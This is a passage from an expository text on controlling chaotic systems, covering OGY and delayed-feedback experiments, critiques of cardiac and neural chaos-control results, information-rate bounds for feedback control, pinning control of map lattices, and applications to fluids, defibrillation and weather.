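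The method suits systems that are too fast for a computer to analyse between cycles. Experimenters have applied it to an electronic circuit running at about 10 million cycles per second. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, addressed the same problem by calculating each OGY nudge one or more cycles in advance. This gives the computer more time, but measurement errors grow by a factor of the unstable multiplier during every extra cycle.

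Delayed feedback doesn't work for every orbit. With one unstable direction, and a push that acts directly on the deviation, the deviation follows the rule

next d = L × d + K × (previous d − d)

Deviations die out only if L is less than 1 and K lies between −1 and (1 + L)/2. Both conditions can hold only when L is between −3 and 1. The Hénon multiplier of −1.92 is in that range, and if we ignore the stable direction, any K between −1 and −0.46 works. But if L is 1.5, so that the system leaves the orbit on the same side every time, no value of K works, although a stronger push can slow the escape.

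The general form of this restriction is called the odd-number limitation, because it concerns orbits with an odd number of multipliers above 1. In 2013, Pyragas and V. Novičenko published a way to design controllers that work beyond this limitation (listed in *PDF files of some recent publications*). Delayed feedback also gives the designer less choice of target, because the push vanishes on every orbit whose period matches the delay.

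### A metal ribbon, a circuit and a laser

William Ditto and two colleagues carried out the first OGY experiment in 1990. They used an upright ribbon of magnetic metal, 100 mm long and 0.025 mm thick, whose stiffness changes with the magnetic field around it. They clamped the lowest 35 mm and applied a field that oscillated 0.85 times per second, which made the free part sway chaotically. A light sensor recorded its position once per cycle.

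The team built a map from 2,350 of these readings, taken over about 46 minutes, and located the map's fixed point. They then controlled the ribbon by making small changes to the steady part of the field. Boccaletti and colleagues report that changes of at most 9% kept the ribbon on the orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. The team also held it on an orbit that repeats every two cycles and could switch between the two orbits. The experiment is strong evidence that the method works despite real noise and imperfect estimates, but conditions were favourable because the ribbon moved so slowly that the computer's calculations took only about a thousandth of a cycle.

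Other experiments show that the size of the nudge depends on the target orbit. In 1991, E. R. Hunt controlled a simple chaotic circuit with a variant that corrects the signal only when it falls within a set window. Nudges of about 0.5% held the short orbits. Longer orbits needed about 10%, enough to distort the orbits themselves, and a 21-cycle orbit needed even stronger nudges.

A group led by Rajarshi Roy used the same variant on a laser with many interacting modes of oscillation. When the laser was weakly chaotic, corrections of a few percent held orbits of up to nine cycles. When it was strongly chaotic, the group could still steady the output, but they lost control if they then changed the pump power, because their settings no longer suited the conditions. This shows that control can depend on estimates that stop being true. Later researchers solved the problem by updating the settings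 as the power rose.

### Living tissue, and whether it was chaotic

A piece of heart muscle has no parameter that an experimenter can change quickly enough for OGY control. *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (Garfinkel, 1992) describes a method that moves the state towards the stable direction instead of moving the orbit. The team used the drug ouabain to make rabbit heart tissue beat irregularly. A computer measured the intervals between beats for 5 to 60 seconds and estimated a fixed point and its stable and unstable directions. It then triggered some beats early with electric pulses, which could shorten an interval but not lengthen one.

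The team regularized the rhythm in 8 of 11 attempts. The computer delivered a pulse on at most one beat in three, on average, and the irregular beating returned when the pulses stopped. Pulses at a fixed rate did not regularize the rhythm. But the tissue never settled on the constant interval the team was aiming for. It fell into a pattern that repeated every three beats, which Garfinkel attributes to the tissue, sensor and computer acting together. The relevance to human patients was also unclear, and fibrillation in a whole heart adds chaos that is spread over space.

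Two years later, Schiff, Jerger and Duong applied the technique to slices of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain where seizures often begin (*Controlling chaos in the brain*, 1994). A potassium-rich fluid made the cells fire in irregular bursts. Timed pulses made the intervals between bursts more regular. A reversed version of the method, which pushed the state away from the fixed point, made them less regular. The second result attracted interest because cells fire in unusually regular unison during a seizure.

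Christini and Collins (1995), in *Controlling Neuronal Noise Using Chaos Control*, showed that neither result proves the tissue was chaotic. They simulated a neuron that fires every 0.761 seconds, added random noise, and confirmed that the model had no unstable fixed point. Sequences that seemed to approach a fixed point and then leave it still occurred by chance, and were about as common after the researchers shuffled the intervals into random order. Chaos control nevertheless narrowed the spread of the intervals about as well as it had in the brain slices, and the reversed method widened it. The technique also appeared to control a list of independent random numbers.

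An early pulse reduces the variation by cutting off any interval that would have been too long. Suppose random intervals have a mean of 0.761 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.020, as in Christini and Collins's simplest model. Ending each interval at the mean, unless it has already ended, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.012 without using any information about the system's dynamics. Cardiologists already called this demand pacing. In both the simulations and the brain slices, the intervals below the target remained as scattered as before.

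Part of this objection applies to the rabbit experiment, which relied on the same one-sided pulses and similar signs of chaos. The failure of fixed-rate pulses doesn't rule the objection out, because those pulses also had different effects from chaos control in Christini and Collins's non-chaotic neuron. The three-beat pattern is harder to dismiss, because shortening independent random intervals wouldn't produce one. The objection barely applies to the ribbon, which was nudged in both directions and stayed close to a single orbit for days.

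Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003), in *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus Using Chaos Control and Adaptive Techniques*, returned to the brain slices to test more directly whether the estimated fixed points were real. They forced the tissue onto the estimated fixed point and measured how far the next intervals moved away, then did the same with an arbitrary point nearby. Over 102 trials, the typical shift was 0.26 seconds from the fixed points and 0.40 seconds from the arbitrary ones, which suggests that at least some of the fixed points were real. However, the difference was clear only when the arbitrary interval was shorter than the target, and cell fatigue could have caused it in that case.

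Slutzky and colleagues achieved tight control only briefly, and needed frequent pulses to do so. When they required intervals to stay within 2 milliseconds of the target, the computer stimulated nearly every burst, and the method became demand pacing. They suspected that something similar might explain the more striking results of 1994. The slices probably contained some order, but noise and drift left little of it for a small controller to use.

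### Learning the controller from data

At each step, an OGY controller adjusts one input by a few percent, using measurements and a handful of stored numbers. The precision required of the measurements is calculated separately. Finding the stored numbers can take more work than the control itself. Ditto's team needed thousands of readings from a system that kept behaving in the same way for days.

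Slutzky and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on a stable system by having the controller re-estimate the fixed point and the directions after every burst that the tissue produced unaided. On a noiseless Hénon map, this halved the number of corrections, from about one step in nine to one in 18. In the brain slices it worked clearly better than fixed estimates, but the more often the computer intervened, the fewer natural intervals it had to learn from. Estimates based on too few intervals were erratic, while those based on too many lagged behind the drift. The team later applied a stricter statistical test to a sample of the fixed points that their program had detected during the experiments, and only 23% passed.

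Neural networks can do more of the design. In *Using neural networks for controlling chaos*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) trained a network to bring a chaotic system onto its unstable orbits and keep it there. They based the training on the OGY method, so the network learned a rule that people already knew how to derive.

A University of Texas project that ran from 1995 to 1997, also named *Controlling Chaos*, removed that requirement. It used an evolutionary program, which tries out many networks and creates new ones from the most successful. These networks stabilized noisy logistic and Hénon maps without being given the locations of the fixed points or the number of dimensions in the system. The finished controller can be as small as before, but the search needs a system on which many bad controllers can fail harmlessly. A simulated map is ideal for this, but Garfinkel's heart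 tissue was unsuitable because it beat irregularly for a few minutes at most and then stopped for good.

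## Work out how much information the controller needs

Ashby's law concerns the number of different responses a controller can make. The controller that steadied the Hénon map had only one input, but a single input can take many values. In a chaotic system the disturbances never stop, because each step enlarges differences that were too small to notice a few steps earlier. The controller therefore needs a steady supply of information about the state, and the minimum data rate measures how much it needs in bits per step.

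### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

Touchette and Lloyd measure control by the entropy it removes from the system's state. Their bound is

entropy removed ≤ U + I

Here I is the information the controller measures, and U is the most entropy any single action could remove without a measurement, from any starting probability distribution. Each bit the controller measures therefore lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond U.

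The proof treats a feedback controller as a collection of blind ones. Once a measurement arrives, the controller faces a narrower range of possible states and picks one action for all of them. A blind controller that started with the same narrower range would be in exactly the same position, so the action removes at most U. Before the action, the average entropy that remained after the measurement was H(initial state) − I, by the definition of I. Someone who never saw the measurement is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who did. Together these steps give

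H(final state) ≥ H(initial state) − I − U

When a controller can only keep or flip a single bit, U is zero because both actions only rearrange the two states. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, reading it gives the controller one bit of information and lets it remove one bit of entropy, the most the bound allows.

Touchette and Lloyd also consider a faulty sensor. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits, and flipping the bit whenever the sensor reads 1 removes exactly that much uncertainty. If the bit is already 0 with probability 0.9, the sensor still supplies 0.21 bits, but the controller gains nothing from them, because the same rule leaves the bit at 0 with probability 0.9.

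The bound has the same structure as Ashby's extended law. The uncertain starting state is the disturbance, U is what one response can absorb, and I replaces the variety of the responses. In Wang and colleagues' version, the entropy of the output is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the channel's capacity. This version omits U, so the stiff dial is a counterexample to it too.

Some writers on AI alignment use the bound in reverse. If a policy removes more entropy than any blind policy could, it must have information about its surroundings. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats this information as probably necessary for a world model, but not sufficient. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* extends the reasoning from removing entropy to pursuing a goal.

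### A test on the logistic map

If every available setting of r makes the logistic map chaotic, U is negative, because even the best blind action adds entropy. To stop its uncertainty from growing, the controller has to gain at least as much information from measurement at each step as that action adds in entropy.

Suppose a sensor divides the possible values of x into cells of width m, and the controller keeps x within a band of width w. All states in one cell receive the same nudge, which shifts them together while the map stretches the cell. The controller can place the stretched cells on top of one another, but it can't make the band narrower than one of them. Using the Lyapunov exponent λ for the average stretching, Touchette and Lloyd obtain

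w ≥ e^λ × m

They tested this by simulating about 10,000 controlled trajectories at a time, for four target points and a range of sensor resolutions. The last column of the table is the stretching at the fixed point itself, calculated from the slope 2 − r:

| r | Fixed point | λ | Average stretching, e^λ | Stretching at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5950 | 0.7218 | 0.1745 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
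| 3.6825 | 0.7284 | 0.3461 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 3.7825 | 0.7356 | 0.4088 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| 3.9290 | 0.7455 | 0.5488 | 1.73 | 1.93 |

At r = 3.7825, the formula implies that a controller whose sensor has cells 0.001 wide can't hold x in a band narrower than about 0.0015. In the simulations, the bands were never narrower than the formula allows and were only slightly wider.

But λ is an average over the whole attractor, and a well-controlled system stays in a tiny part of it. Near the fixed point the multiplier is −1.7825, so a very narrow band must be at least 1.78 cells wide. The controller needs log₂ 1.7825 = 0.83 bits per step, not the 0.59 that the average exponent implies.

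The difference may also explain a discrepancy in a second test, which gave the sensor random errors instead of cells. At r = 3.7825, the formula for this case gives a minimum variance of x of 1.27 times the variance of the sensor's errors. The simulated variances were well above the predicted minimum for all four targets. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the excess to the way the controller mixes states that produce overlapping readings, and fit it with a larger effective exponent. Using the multiplier at the fixed point raises the minimum from 1.27 to 2.18. If the controller applies the correction from their earlier simulation, seven times the measured deviation, a linear calculation gives a ratio of 2.25.

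### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers reached a similar result by asking how slow a feedback channel can be. For a linear system, the data-rate theorem requires

bits per step > log₂|L₁| + log₂|L₂| + …

where the sum covers only the unstable multipliers, those larger than 1 in size. Given enough time to average over, a suitable design can stabilize the system at any rate above this minimum. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, list several versions of the theorem, which differ in their assumptions about noise and in what counts as stable.

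A very crude controller for the logistic map at r = 3.7825 shows where the logarithm comes from. Its sensor reports only whether x is above or below the fixed point, which is one bit per step. The controller raises r by 0.046 (1.2%) when x is above and lowers it by the same amount when x is below. If x starts within 0.01 of the fixed point, it stays within that distance indefinitely, although it never settles at the fixed point.

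This works because the sensor cuts the band in half, and one step stretches each half to less than the width of the whole band. The nudge then moves the stretched half back inside. If the multiplier were −2.5, each half would become 25% wider than the band and no nudge could make it fit, so the sensor would have to distinguish at least three parts. In general, the number of parts must be at least the size of the multiplier. With several unstable directions, the sizes of the multipliers multiply, so their logarithms add.

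Stable directions add nothing to the information the controller needs, because deviations along them shrink without control. They don't reduce it either, so the minimum for the Hénon fixed point is log₂ 1.924 = 0.94 bits per step. Near the fixed point, the Hénon map shrinks any small area to 30% of its size at each step, but it also stretches that area along the unstable direction, and the system escapes that way. The Touchette-Lloyd bound would require no information if applied to the whole two-dimensional state, because the state's entropy falls with the area even without control. The data-rate theorem avoids this problem by counting the unstable direction separately.

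### When a stable system still needs measurements

The theorem gives the rate needed to stop deviations from growing without limit. Keeping the system close to a target despite noise requires a higher rate. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derived a bound for this case. The information rate must be at least the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller switched off. In a steady state, the controller has to remove entropy as fast as the uncontrolled motion adds it, and removing it takes information.

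Their simplest example is a bit that flips at random, on average once per second. Keeping it at 0 for 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information per second, and keeping it there for 99% of the time takes at least 6.5. The controller that uses the least information sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong value. In the 70% case, it does this an average of 0.43 times per second spent in the correct state. A controller that never did this would need to distinguish the two states more sharply than the target requires.

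The bound also shows that precise control can require a lot of information. Suppose that deviations halve every second without control, while steady random noise keeps creating new ones. The uncontrolled system settles into a certain spread. Making that spread s times narrower takes at least s² − 1 bits per second, so the minimum is 3 bits per second to halve it and 99 to reduce it to a tenth. The data-rate theorem gives a minimum of zero in both cases, because the system is stable.

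A firm boundary can have the same effect. In an example from *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2017), each step halves x, adds a control between −1 and 1, and adds an unpredictable disturbance between −3 and 3. The controller must keep x between −4 and 4. Without control, x could never settle above 6 or below −6, so it would not grow without limit, but it could still cross the boundary.

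Halving the allowed range of 8 leaves a range of 4. The disturbance can spread any state over a range of 6, so the uncertainty before it arrives can be at most 2. The controller therefore has to divide the range of 4 into at least two parts, which takes one bit per step. If the disturbance were between −2 and 2, the controller wouldn't need to measure anything. The amount of information it needs depends on the safety margin as well as on the system's instability.

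### Keeping a system inside a region

Many goals, like this one, only require a system to stay within limits, not to stay at a particular point. Invariance entropy measures the data rate needed for such goals, including in nonlinear systems.

Invariance entropy is based on the smallest number of preset control sequences such that, from every starting state in the allowed region, at least one keeps the system inside for T steps. A controller with n bits of information can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿ sequences. Invariance entropy is the long-run growth rate of the number of sequences needed, in bits per step. If that number doubles with every extra step, the invariance entropy is one bit per step.

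In *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004) had earlier introduced a measure based on dividing the region into overlapping pieces. In *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, Kawan and Delvenne (2014) note that the two measures agree when both use the same setting. For a small region around a fixed point, the result is again the sum from the data-rate theorem.

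In larger regions, the answer can be much lower. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, studied chaotic sets and found a lower bound that subtracts one kind of instability from another:

data rate ≥ total instability − instability that doesn't lead out of the region

If the region contains a whole chaotic attractor, the two terms can cancel. For example, the logistic map at r = 3.7825 stays within its natural range without control, even though nearby states continue to separate, so keeping it there takes no information. Holding it near the fixed point takes 0.83 bits per step because most of its natural motion falls outside that smaller region.

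Other cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a map triples every small gap and a third of the states in the region leave at each step. The total instability is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The remaining states can follow two paths at each step, which accounts for 1 bit of harmless instability. The difference, 0.58 bits, is also the rate at which states escape. Kawan proved that controllers can achieve the lower bound when the target is a periodic orbit or an attractor, but the general case remained open.

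The data rate that one part of a system needs can also depend on how much information the other parts receive. Kawan and Delvenne consider two chaotic systems that must stay close to each other but may go anywhere together. One can do without any information if the other receives twice as much. In controllable linear systems, each part has its own minimum, so such trades aren't possible.

### What has to be matched

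*Complexity Control* (2024) states Ashby's law as a demand that a governing system have complexity "comparable to the system it is governing". If complexity means dimension, the data-rate results contradict this. The last two rows of the table describe hypothetical systems, held near a fixed point:

| Task | Dimension | Minimum bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the logistic map within its natural range | 1 | 0 |
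| Hold the logistic map near its fixed point (r = 3.7825) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hold the Hénon map near its fixed point | 2 | 0.94 |
| One unstable multiplier of 1.8 and 1,000 stable ones | 1,001 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 unstable multipliers of 1.8 | 1,000 | 848 |

The controller has to match the rate at which the system produces differences that would violate the goal if the controller didn't respond. This rate depends on the goal as much as on the system. It can be low or very high in a large system, so successes in chaos control don't show that every large system is easy to control.

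Seen this way, chaos control obeys Ashby's law. Over 100 steps, a small difference along the Hénon map's unstable direction would grow by a factor of about 10²⁸, and the controller needs roughly 10²⁸ possible sequences of nudges to cancel that growth. Choosing between two nudges at each step gives it 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences, so a short list of responses is enough, as with Ashby's water bath.

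For an AI model, the corresponding rate is how quickly it produces behaviour that needs different corrections, and the number of dimensions in its state doesn't determine this rate.

### What the theorems leave out

The minimum rates apply to a controller whose designer already knows how the system behaves. Learning this is extra work, as it was in the ribbon experiment. Small errors in that knowledge can matter too. Da Silva and Kawan (2016) point out in *Robustness of critical bit rates for practical stabilization of networked control systems* that the required rate can jump when a system's parameters change slightly. They proved that the rate changes smoothly for one class of systems, but only under strong conditions.

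Like Ashby's law, the theorems don't account for how much computation the controller needs. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a single bit, but finding that bit may take an enormous search.

The basic results assume that the controller can see the full state and act on it without delay. Kawan and Delvenne warn that their minimum rates would be too low if the channel introduced delays. *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy* (Hagihara and Nair, 2012) extended the theory to systems the controller observes only partly. A high data rate also can't make up for a weak input. For example, the one-bit controller for the logistic map fails if x starts too far from the fixed point, because its nudges are too small to bring x back.

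Leighton and colleagues don't account for the energy used in control or for goals that change over time. Their proof also requires that the uncontrolled system have no memory, meaning that its next change depends only on its present state. A system that learned from past corrections could still meet this condition if its state included everything it had learned, but that larger state might have new unstable directions. An information rate calculated before the system started learning could then be too low.

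The required data rate doesn't determine how many inputs the controller needs. One finely adjustable input can carry the same number of bits as many coarse ones, but it can't always replace them. If the 1,000 unstable directions in the table's last row are independent and have exactly the same multiplier, one input can't control them all, however precise it is.

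## Decide how many control points a large system needs

Systems that extend over space often have unstable directions with equal multipliers, which a single input can't control. A fluid, a sheet of heart muscle and the atmosphere follow much the same laws at every point, so the same kind of disturbance can grow in many places at once. The simplest model of such a system is a coupled map lattice, a line or ring of maps in which each map responds to its neighbours as well as to its own state. In pinning control, the controller pushes on only a few of these maps, called control sites, and the coupling carries the effect to the rest.

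### Waves on a ring of logistic maps

Grigoriev, Cross and Schuster, in *Pinning Control of Spatiotemporal Chaos* (1997), calculated how few control sites a ring of logistic maps needs. At each step, every site takes a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values, then applies the logistic map to the result:

x_i' = f((1 − 2c) x_i + c x_{i−1} + c x_{i+1}), where f(x) = r x (1 − x)

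The coupling c sets how strongly neighbours influence each other. In the paper's main example r is 4 and c is 0.33, so a site gives almost equal weight to itself and to each neighbour. The goal is to hold every site at the logistic map's fixed point, which is 0.75 for this value of r.

Any small deviation from that state is a sum of waves around the ring. Each wave grows or shrinks independently of the others, with a multiplier that depends on its wavelength:

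multiplier = (2 − r) × [1 − 2c(1 − cos(360° ÷ wavelength))]

Averaging with neighbours flattens short waves but hardly affects long ones. A ring of eight sites has three unstable directions and five stable ones:

| Wavelength (sites) | Independent waves | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| All sites equal | 1 | −2.00 |
| 8 | 2 | −1.61 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.68 |
| 2.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 |

Most wavelengths have two independent waves, one shifted a quarter of a wavelength around the ring from the other. The two waves in each pair share a multiplier, and these pairs determine how many control sites the ring needs.

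### Why two sites, and why not opposite each other

OGY control, which nudges a parameter of the whole system, doesn't work here. Changing r shifts every site by the same amount, so it corrects only the deviation that all sites share. The controller has to push on particular sites instead.

Suppose the controller pushes only site 8. The push reaches sites 1 and 7 equally, then sites 2 and 6, then sites 3 and 5. If one side of the ring is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, no push at site 8 can reduce the difference, which grows by 61% per step. Adding a second control point at site 4, directly opposite, doesn't fix this, because its pushes also reach both sides equally.

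Controllers cannot influence a wave that is zero at every control site. No wave on the ring is zero at two neighbouring sites, so controllers at two neighbouring sites can influence every wave. Grigoriev and colleagues rely on a general rule that the minimum number of inputs equals the largest number of independent directions that share a multiplier. For a ring of any length, this number is two.

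The same reasoning explains why Hu and Qu needed so many control sites in 1994, when they tried to control the ring with evenly spaced single sites. Even spacing always leaves some waves with zeros at all the control sites, and control works only if those waves are stable. With r = 4 and c = 0.33, a wave six sites long has zeros at control sites spaced three apart, and its multiplier is −1.34, so it is unstable. Even spacing therefore requires controlling every second site, or 64 sites on a ring of 128.

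### Finding the feedback gains

Each control site's push is a weighted sum of the deviations at all the sites, so two control sites on a ring of eight need 16 weights, or gains. One way to find the gains is to choose the multipliers the controlled system should have and solve for the gains that produce them, but this becomes numerically unreliable beyond about ten variables. Grigoriev and colleagues instead used linear-quadratic control, which finds the gains that minimize the sum of the squares of all future deviations and pushes.

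A single logistic map at r = 4 shows the trade-off. If its deviation is d, the next deviation is −2d plus the push. A push of 2d removes the deviation in one step, and the squared deviations and squared pushes then add up to d² + (2d)² = 5d². The smallest possible total is 4.24d², reached when each push is 1.618 times the current deviation (a gain of 1.618), which leaves 38% of the deviation after each step. For a ring, a computer works backwards, finding the push that minimizes the total with one step left, then with two, and so on until the gains stop changing.

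On the ring of eight, the sites farthest from a control site have the largest gains, because a push weakens as it spreads and must start out strong to affect them. Keeping the pushes small also helps because the linear rule works only close to the target, and with larger gains the system must come even closer before control can begin.

### From 8 sites to 128

Applying the data-rate theorem to the three unstable multipliers gives a minimum rate of log₂ 2 + 2 log₂ 1.61, or about 2.4 bits per step, though Grigoriev and colleagues didn't calculate this. A longer ring has more waves, and at any length about two fifths of them are unstable, namely those with wavelengths above about 4.7 sites. By the same calculation, the minimum rate grows by about 0.29 bits per step for each added site. A ring of 128 sites has 55 unstable directions and needs about 37 bits per step.

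The minimum of two control sites is enough for a ring of any size only if precision is perfect. A push shrinks by a factor of c for each site it crosses, while noise on the far side doubles at every step. With c = 0.4, the push therefore weakens relative to the noise by a factor of five per site. If the noise is 10⁻¹⁴, about the rounding error of an ordinary computer, the push can overcome the noise up to 20 sites away in each direction, which allows a ring of 40. In simulations the limit was about 34. Noise of one part in a million would reduce the estimated limit from 40 to 17.

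Grigoriev and colleagues divided the ring of 128 sites into 16 blocks of eight, with a control site at each end of every block. These 32 control sites cancel the influence of neighbouring blocks and replace it with influence from the opposite end of the same block, so each block behaves like a separate ring of eight. The control sites also apply the feedback that holds each block at its target. Starting from random values, the simulated lattice reached the uniform state and stayed there.

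The blocks could have been longer if noise were the only constraint, but short blocks reduce the wait for control to begin. Linear feedback can start only when all the sites it controls are near the target at the same time. If each site were independently in range one step in four, eight sites would all be in range about once in 65,000 steps, and 128 sites about once in 10⁷⁷. The researchers never saw purely linear control capture a ring of more than 40 sites. Dividing the ring into blocks solves this problem, but the controller then has to know the full equations to cancel the coupling between blocks, whereas linear feedback needs only their slopes near the target.

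### How sparse control amplifies noise

A controlled ring that is stable in the long run can still magnify small disturbances for a while. Egolf and Socolar (1997), in *Failure of linear control in noisy coupled map lattices*, measured this noise amplification for rings with two neighbouring control sites. They treated the system as linear and divided the typical size of the deviations by the size of the noise that causes them to get an amplification factor.

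For 20 sites with r = 3.3 and c = 0.30, the factor is about 329,000. The system is otherwise easy to control, since a single logistic map isn't chaotic at this value of r and the data-rate theorem requires only about 1.5 bits per step for the whole ring. The difficulty comes from how far corrections have to travel. By the time a correction reaches a disturbance nine sites from the nearest control site, the disturbance can have grown tenfold, and only about a five-thousandth of the correction arrives. Corrections strong enough to work at that distance are enormous near the control sites.

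In a truly linear system, even this would not end control, since the deviations would be large compared with the noise but would stay bounded. The logistic map's curvature changes that. It adds an error of about r times the square of the deviation, and the controller amplifies this error along with the noise. If G is the amplification factor, s the noise and D the typical deviation, then

D = G × √(s² + r²D⁴)

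This equation has a solution only if s is at most 1/(2rG²). With more noise, the errors compound and the deviations keep growing. For the ring of 20, the limit on s is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Typical deviations at that noise level are still below one millionth, so allowing larger pushes wouldn't help.

The table gives some of Egolf and Socolar's amplification factors, with the noise limit that their criterion implies for each:

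| Sites | r | Coupling | Amplification | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 1,122 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 412 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 3.1 | 0.30 | 3,362 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 328,814 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 31,615 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 679 million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Moderate coupling helps by carrying corrections farther, but very strong coupling makes neighbouring sites overshoot in opposite directions, which adds fast-growing waves. Egolf and Socolar simulated rings of 10 and 20 sites in runs of 20,000 steps, and control failed at close to the predicted noise levels. They couldn't rule out that other gains would tolerate much more noise. But few physical systems have noise low enough for even the best case in the table, so a real controller of this kind would need its control sites much closer together.

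The controller pushes the ring at only these two sites, but it calculates those pushes from measurements of all 20 sites.

Grigoriev, Lall and Dullerud, in *Localized Optimal Control of Spatiotemporal Chaos* (1997), removed the other sensors and measured only the two control sites. The controller then has to estimate the state of the other sites from effects that reach the control sites later. To do this, it keeps an internal state with at least as many numbers as the ring has sites, so it needs fewer sensors but a model as large as the system. Its gains minimize the worst-case noise amplification, and it held a ring of eight sites on several orbits with noise of one part in a million. But information now has to travel to the control sites before a correction can travel back, which halves the longest ring that two sites can control.

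All these designs start from known equations. *Probabilistic Synchronization of Pinning Control* (Herzallah, 2016) instead proposes estimating the lattice's behaviour with neural networks, which adds a learning problem to the control problem.

### Fluids

The state of a fluid has infinitely many dimensions, since the velocity can differ at every point. But friction damps the smallest motions, and mathematicians have proved for many equations with this kind of damping that finitely many measurements determine the long-run behaviour. If two solutions agree at enough points from some time onwards, they eventually agree everywhere.

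Lunasin and Titi (2015) use this fact to design controllers in *Finite determining parameters feedback control for distributed nonlinear dissipative systems*. Their method divides a line into segments, measures the average in each and pushes against it. The number of segments needed rises with the number of unstable waves, as on the ring of maps. In one simulation, ten segments stabilized a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that reacts as it spreads. They chose ten to match a rough formula for the number of unstable waves, but a direct count gives four. The feedback was also less than a tenth as strong as their theorem requires, so the theorem's conditions are conservative.

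Determining a system's long-run behaviour can take fewer points than controlling it. For the same equation, measurements at two points close together are enough, but Lunasin and Titi left open whether a controller could stabilize the equation by acting at only two points.

Turbulence is a harder test. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, simulated turbulent flow between two walls on a grid of 368,640 points. Their controller measures how fast fluid moves towards or away from each wall at a short distance from it, then blows or sucks fluid through the wall at the opposite velocity. This weakens the eddies that cause drag. The controller has only two adjustable numbers, the distance from the wall at which it measures and the strength of its response. The best settings reduced drag by about 26%.

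The controller uses only two numbers to control a system with hundreds of thousands of variables, but it senses a whole plane of the flow and acts over the whole wall. On this grid, that means 4,096 measurements and 4,096 pushes at each wall, so the result is weaker evidence for small controllers than it first appears. The rule can be this simple because the same local response works everywhere. The goal is also modest, since the flow remains turbulent and only its average drag has to fall.

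Sensing would also be difficult in a laboratory. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that sensors can rarely capture the full state of a turbulent flow, so a controller usually has to reconstruct the rest from a model.

### Heart tissue

During fibrillation, chaotic waves of electrical excitation stop the heart from pumping. Doctors end fibrillation with a strong shock that can damage tissue and cause severe pain. A weaker treatment would only have to extinguish the waves, not hold the heart on an unstable orbit. Once the waves are gone, the tissue rests until the next normal beat and needs no more control.

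A well-timed shock can work with less energy. In two-dimensional simulations, *The role of pulse timing in cardiac defibrillation* (2023) found that weak shocks rarely work on average but succeed much more often during certain short intervals. In *Ultra-low-energy defibrillation through adjoint optimization*, Garzon and Grigoriev (2024) used a computer model to calculate how each small change in a pulse would affect the outcome. Their optimized pulses needed about a thousandth of the energy of an existing low-energy method. According to the publisher, AIP Publishing, the pulses block the rotating waves in regions where tiny changes decide whether a wave can pass. To reproduce this in a patient, doctors would presumably need to know the state of the heart in similar detail.

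A third dimension makes control harder. *Defibrillation via the Elimination of Spiral Turbulence* (2001) describes a coarse mesh of control lines on the surface of simulated tissue. Weak pulses along the lines ended the chaotic activity in a sheet 220 units wide, but only if the sheet was no more than 4 units thick. Thicker tissue would need control surfaces inside it, because pulses at the surface couldn't control the waves below.

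Roshan, Dierckx and Majumder (2026), in *Intrinsic memory limits resonant control of complex cardiac spiral waves*, studied a much smaller controller. Whenever a wave passes its one sensor, the controller applies a weak pulse to the whole simulated tissue. The pulses are meant to push a single spiral wave to the edge, where it disappears. In this tissue, each spot's response to a wave depends on how recently the last one passed, and the spiral's tip traces a five-petaled flower every 384 milliseconds.

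The standard version of this method often stalls. The sensor triggers about three pulses while the tip traces one flower, and each pulse shifts the spiral in a direction that depends on where the tip is. At many distances from the sensor, the three shifts nearly cancel. When the sensor is close to the spiral's centre, they pull the spiral towards the sensor and trap it there. Stronger pulses don't solve the problem, because they can break the spiral into several waves.

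Roshan and colleagues replaced each pulse with a train of 100 much weaker ones. The spiral then drifted to the edge and vanished in all 81 simulations, each with the sensor in a different place. This took 22 seconds on average on a square of tissue 12 cm across. One sensor and one input were enough because the input reached all the tissue at once and the target was a single organized wave, whereas fibrillation can involve many broken waves.

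These methods have not replaced the strong shock. *Chaos control in cardiac dynamics* (2024), which reports energy savings from feedback-timed pulses in several heart models, still describes defibrillation without side effects as an open challenge. According to the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *Chaos Control* page, simple sequences of weak pulses have had remarkable success but need further optimization before the energy savings matter in the clinic.

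### Weather

People have tried to weaken real storms since 1961, when an American aircraft released silver iodide into a hurricane. The experiments continued as Project Stormfury, which ended by 1983, and nobody could confirm a reliable effect. Research continues mainly in simulations. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) tests small changes in weather models trained on data, and describes a Japanese programme that aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050.

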